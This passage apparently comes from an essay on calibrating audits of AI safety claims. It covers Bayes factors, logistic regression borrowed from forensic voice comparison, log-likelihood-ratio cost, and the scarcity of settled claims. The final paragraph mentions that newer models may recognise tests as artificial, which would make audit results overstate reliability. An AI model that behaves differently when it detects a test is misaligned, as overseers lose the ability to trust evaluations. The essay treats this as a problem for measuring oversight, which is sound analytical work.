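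If the analyst forgets to correct the intercept, her credence rises to 0.931, because she counts the high share of true claims in the file on top of her own prior. If she uses only the slope, her credence rises to 0.957, because she still treats 0.5 as the neutral score.

The share of true claims in the file need not match the share in the world. False claims may be rare, so she could include every one she can find and an equal number of true claims. This changes the intercept, which she corrects anyway, and leaves the slope unchanged apart from sampling error. But she must not select claims by their scores. If people discover false claims mainly when a poor audit score prompts them to check, the file will be missing false claims with good scores, and the regression will make audits seem more informative than they are.

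The log Bayes factor may not be linear in the audit score either. It is exactly linear if the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the variances differ, it is a curve, and the analyst needs a different loss.

Forensic scientists use this method to compare voices. Their software gives each pair of recordings a similarity score that isn't a probability. The examiner scores many pairs from a database in which she knows whether the same person was speaking, and fits a logistic regression. She then subtracts the logarithm of the ratio of same-speaker pairs to different-speaker pairs from the fitted log odds. The resulting formula converts the score in a criminal case into a likelihood ratio (LR), another name for the Bayes factor. The court decides what prior odds to combine it with.

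To check the formula, examiners apply it to new pairs and calculate the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs)

On the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a perfect method scores 0, a method that always gives an LR of 1 scores 1, and a misleading method can score higher than 1. The measure therefore penalises overconfidence, which most of the methods for choosing a learning rate from three audits could not do. If we treat compliant and non-compliant readings like the two kinds of pairs, and use the most favourable Bayes factors from Gujarat, the old audit system scores 0.80 and the reformed one scores 0.31.

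### The shortage of settled claims

A voice examiner can create thousands of pairs from a database of recordings. Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI developers' safety claims. Barrett and colleagues, who found confidence in safety cases hard to quantify, had no record of how past cases had turned out. Nobody can add Anthropic's claim of "very low" risk or OpenAI's claim of sufficiently minimised risk to such a record until someone specifies what would show each claim to be true or false.

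A handful of entries would not be enough. Suppose an analyst finds ten true claims, nine of which passed a pass/fail audit, and ten false ones, five of which passed. Her estimate of the Bayes factor of a pass is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The standard error of its logarithm is

√(0.1/9 + 0.5/5) = 0.333

so a 95% interval for the Bayes factor runs from about 0.94 to 3.46. With twenty settled claims, she can't rule out that a pass is worthless. With a hundred of each kind and the same pass rates, the interval would be 1.46 to 2.21.

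Very small files can also make the regression fail. If three true claims had scores below 0.3 and the only false one had a score of 0.6, a steeper line would always fit the outcomes better, and the estimated learning rate would be infinite. A file with no false claims is worse, because it contains no information about how often false claims pass. A prior on the slope can keep the estimate finite, but with so few cases the prior would largely determine the answer.

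Developers and laboratories could fill the file by settling narrow claims like H on a schedule. If each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index made one such claim every quarter, and an outside laboratory settled all of them, the file would grow by 36 entries a year. It would take more than five years to reach 200 entries, and longer to reach 100 false claims if most claims were true. Claims by the same developer would also tend to be true or false together, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims.

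By then the early entries might be out of date. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A learning rate estimated from models that took the audit for ordinary work could be too high for models that recognise it as a test. Hsu and Arnesen's method is a faster check because researchers can compare each new model's behaviour in tests and in real use without waiting for a safety claim to be settled. It measures how well a test score predicts ordinary behaviour, but not how well ordinary behaviour predicts whether every attack on a sealed list will fail.
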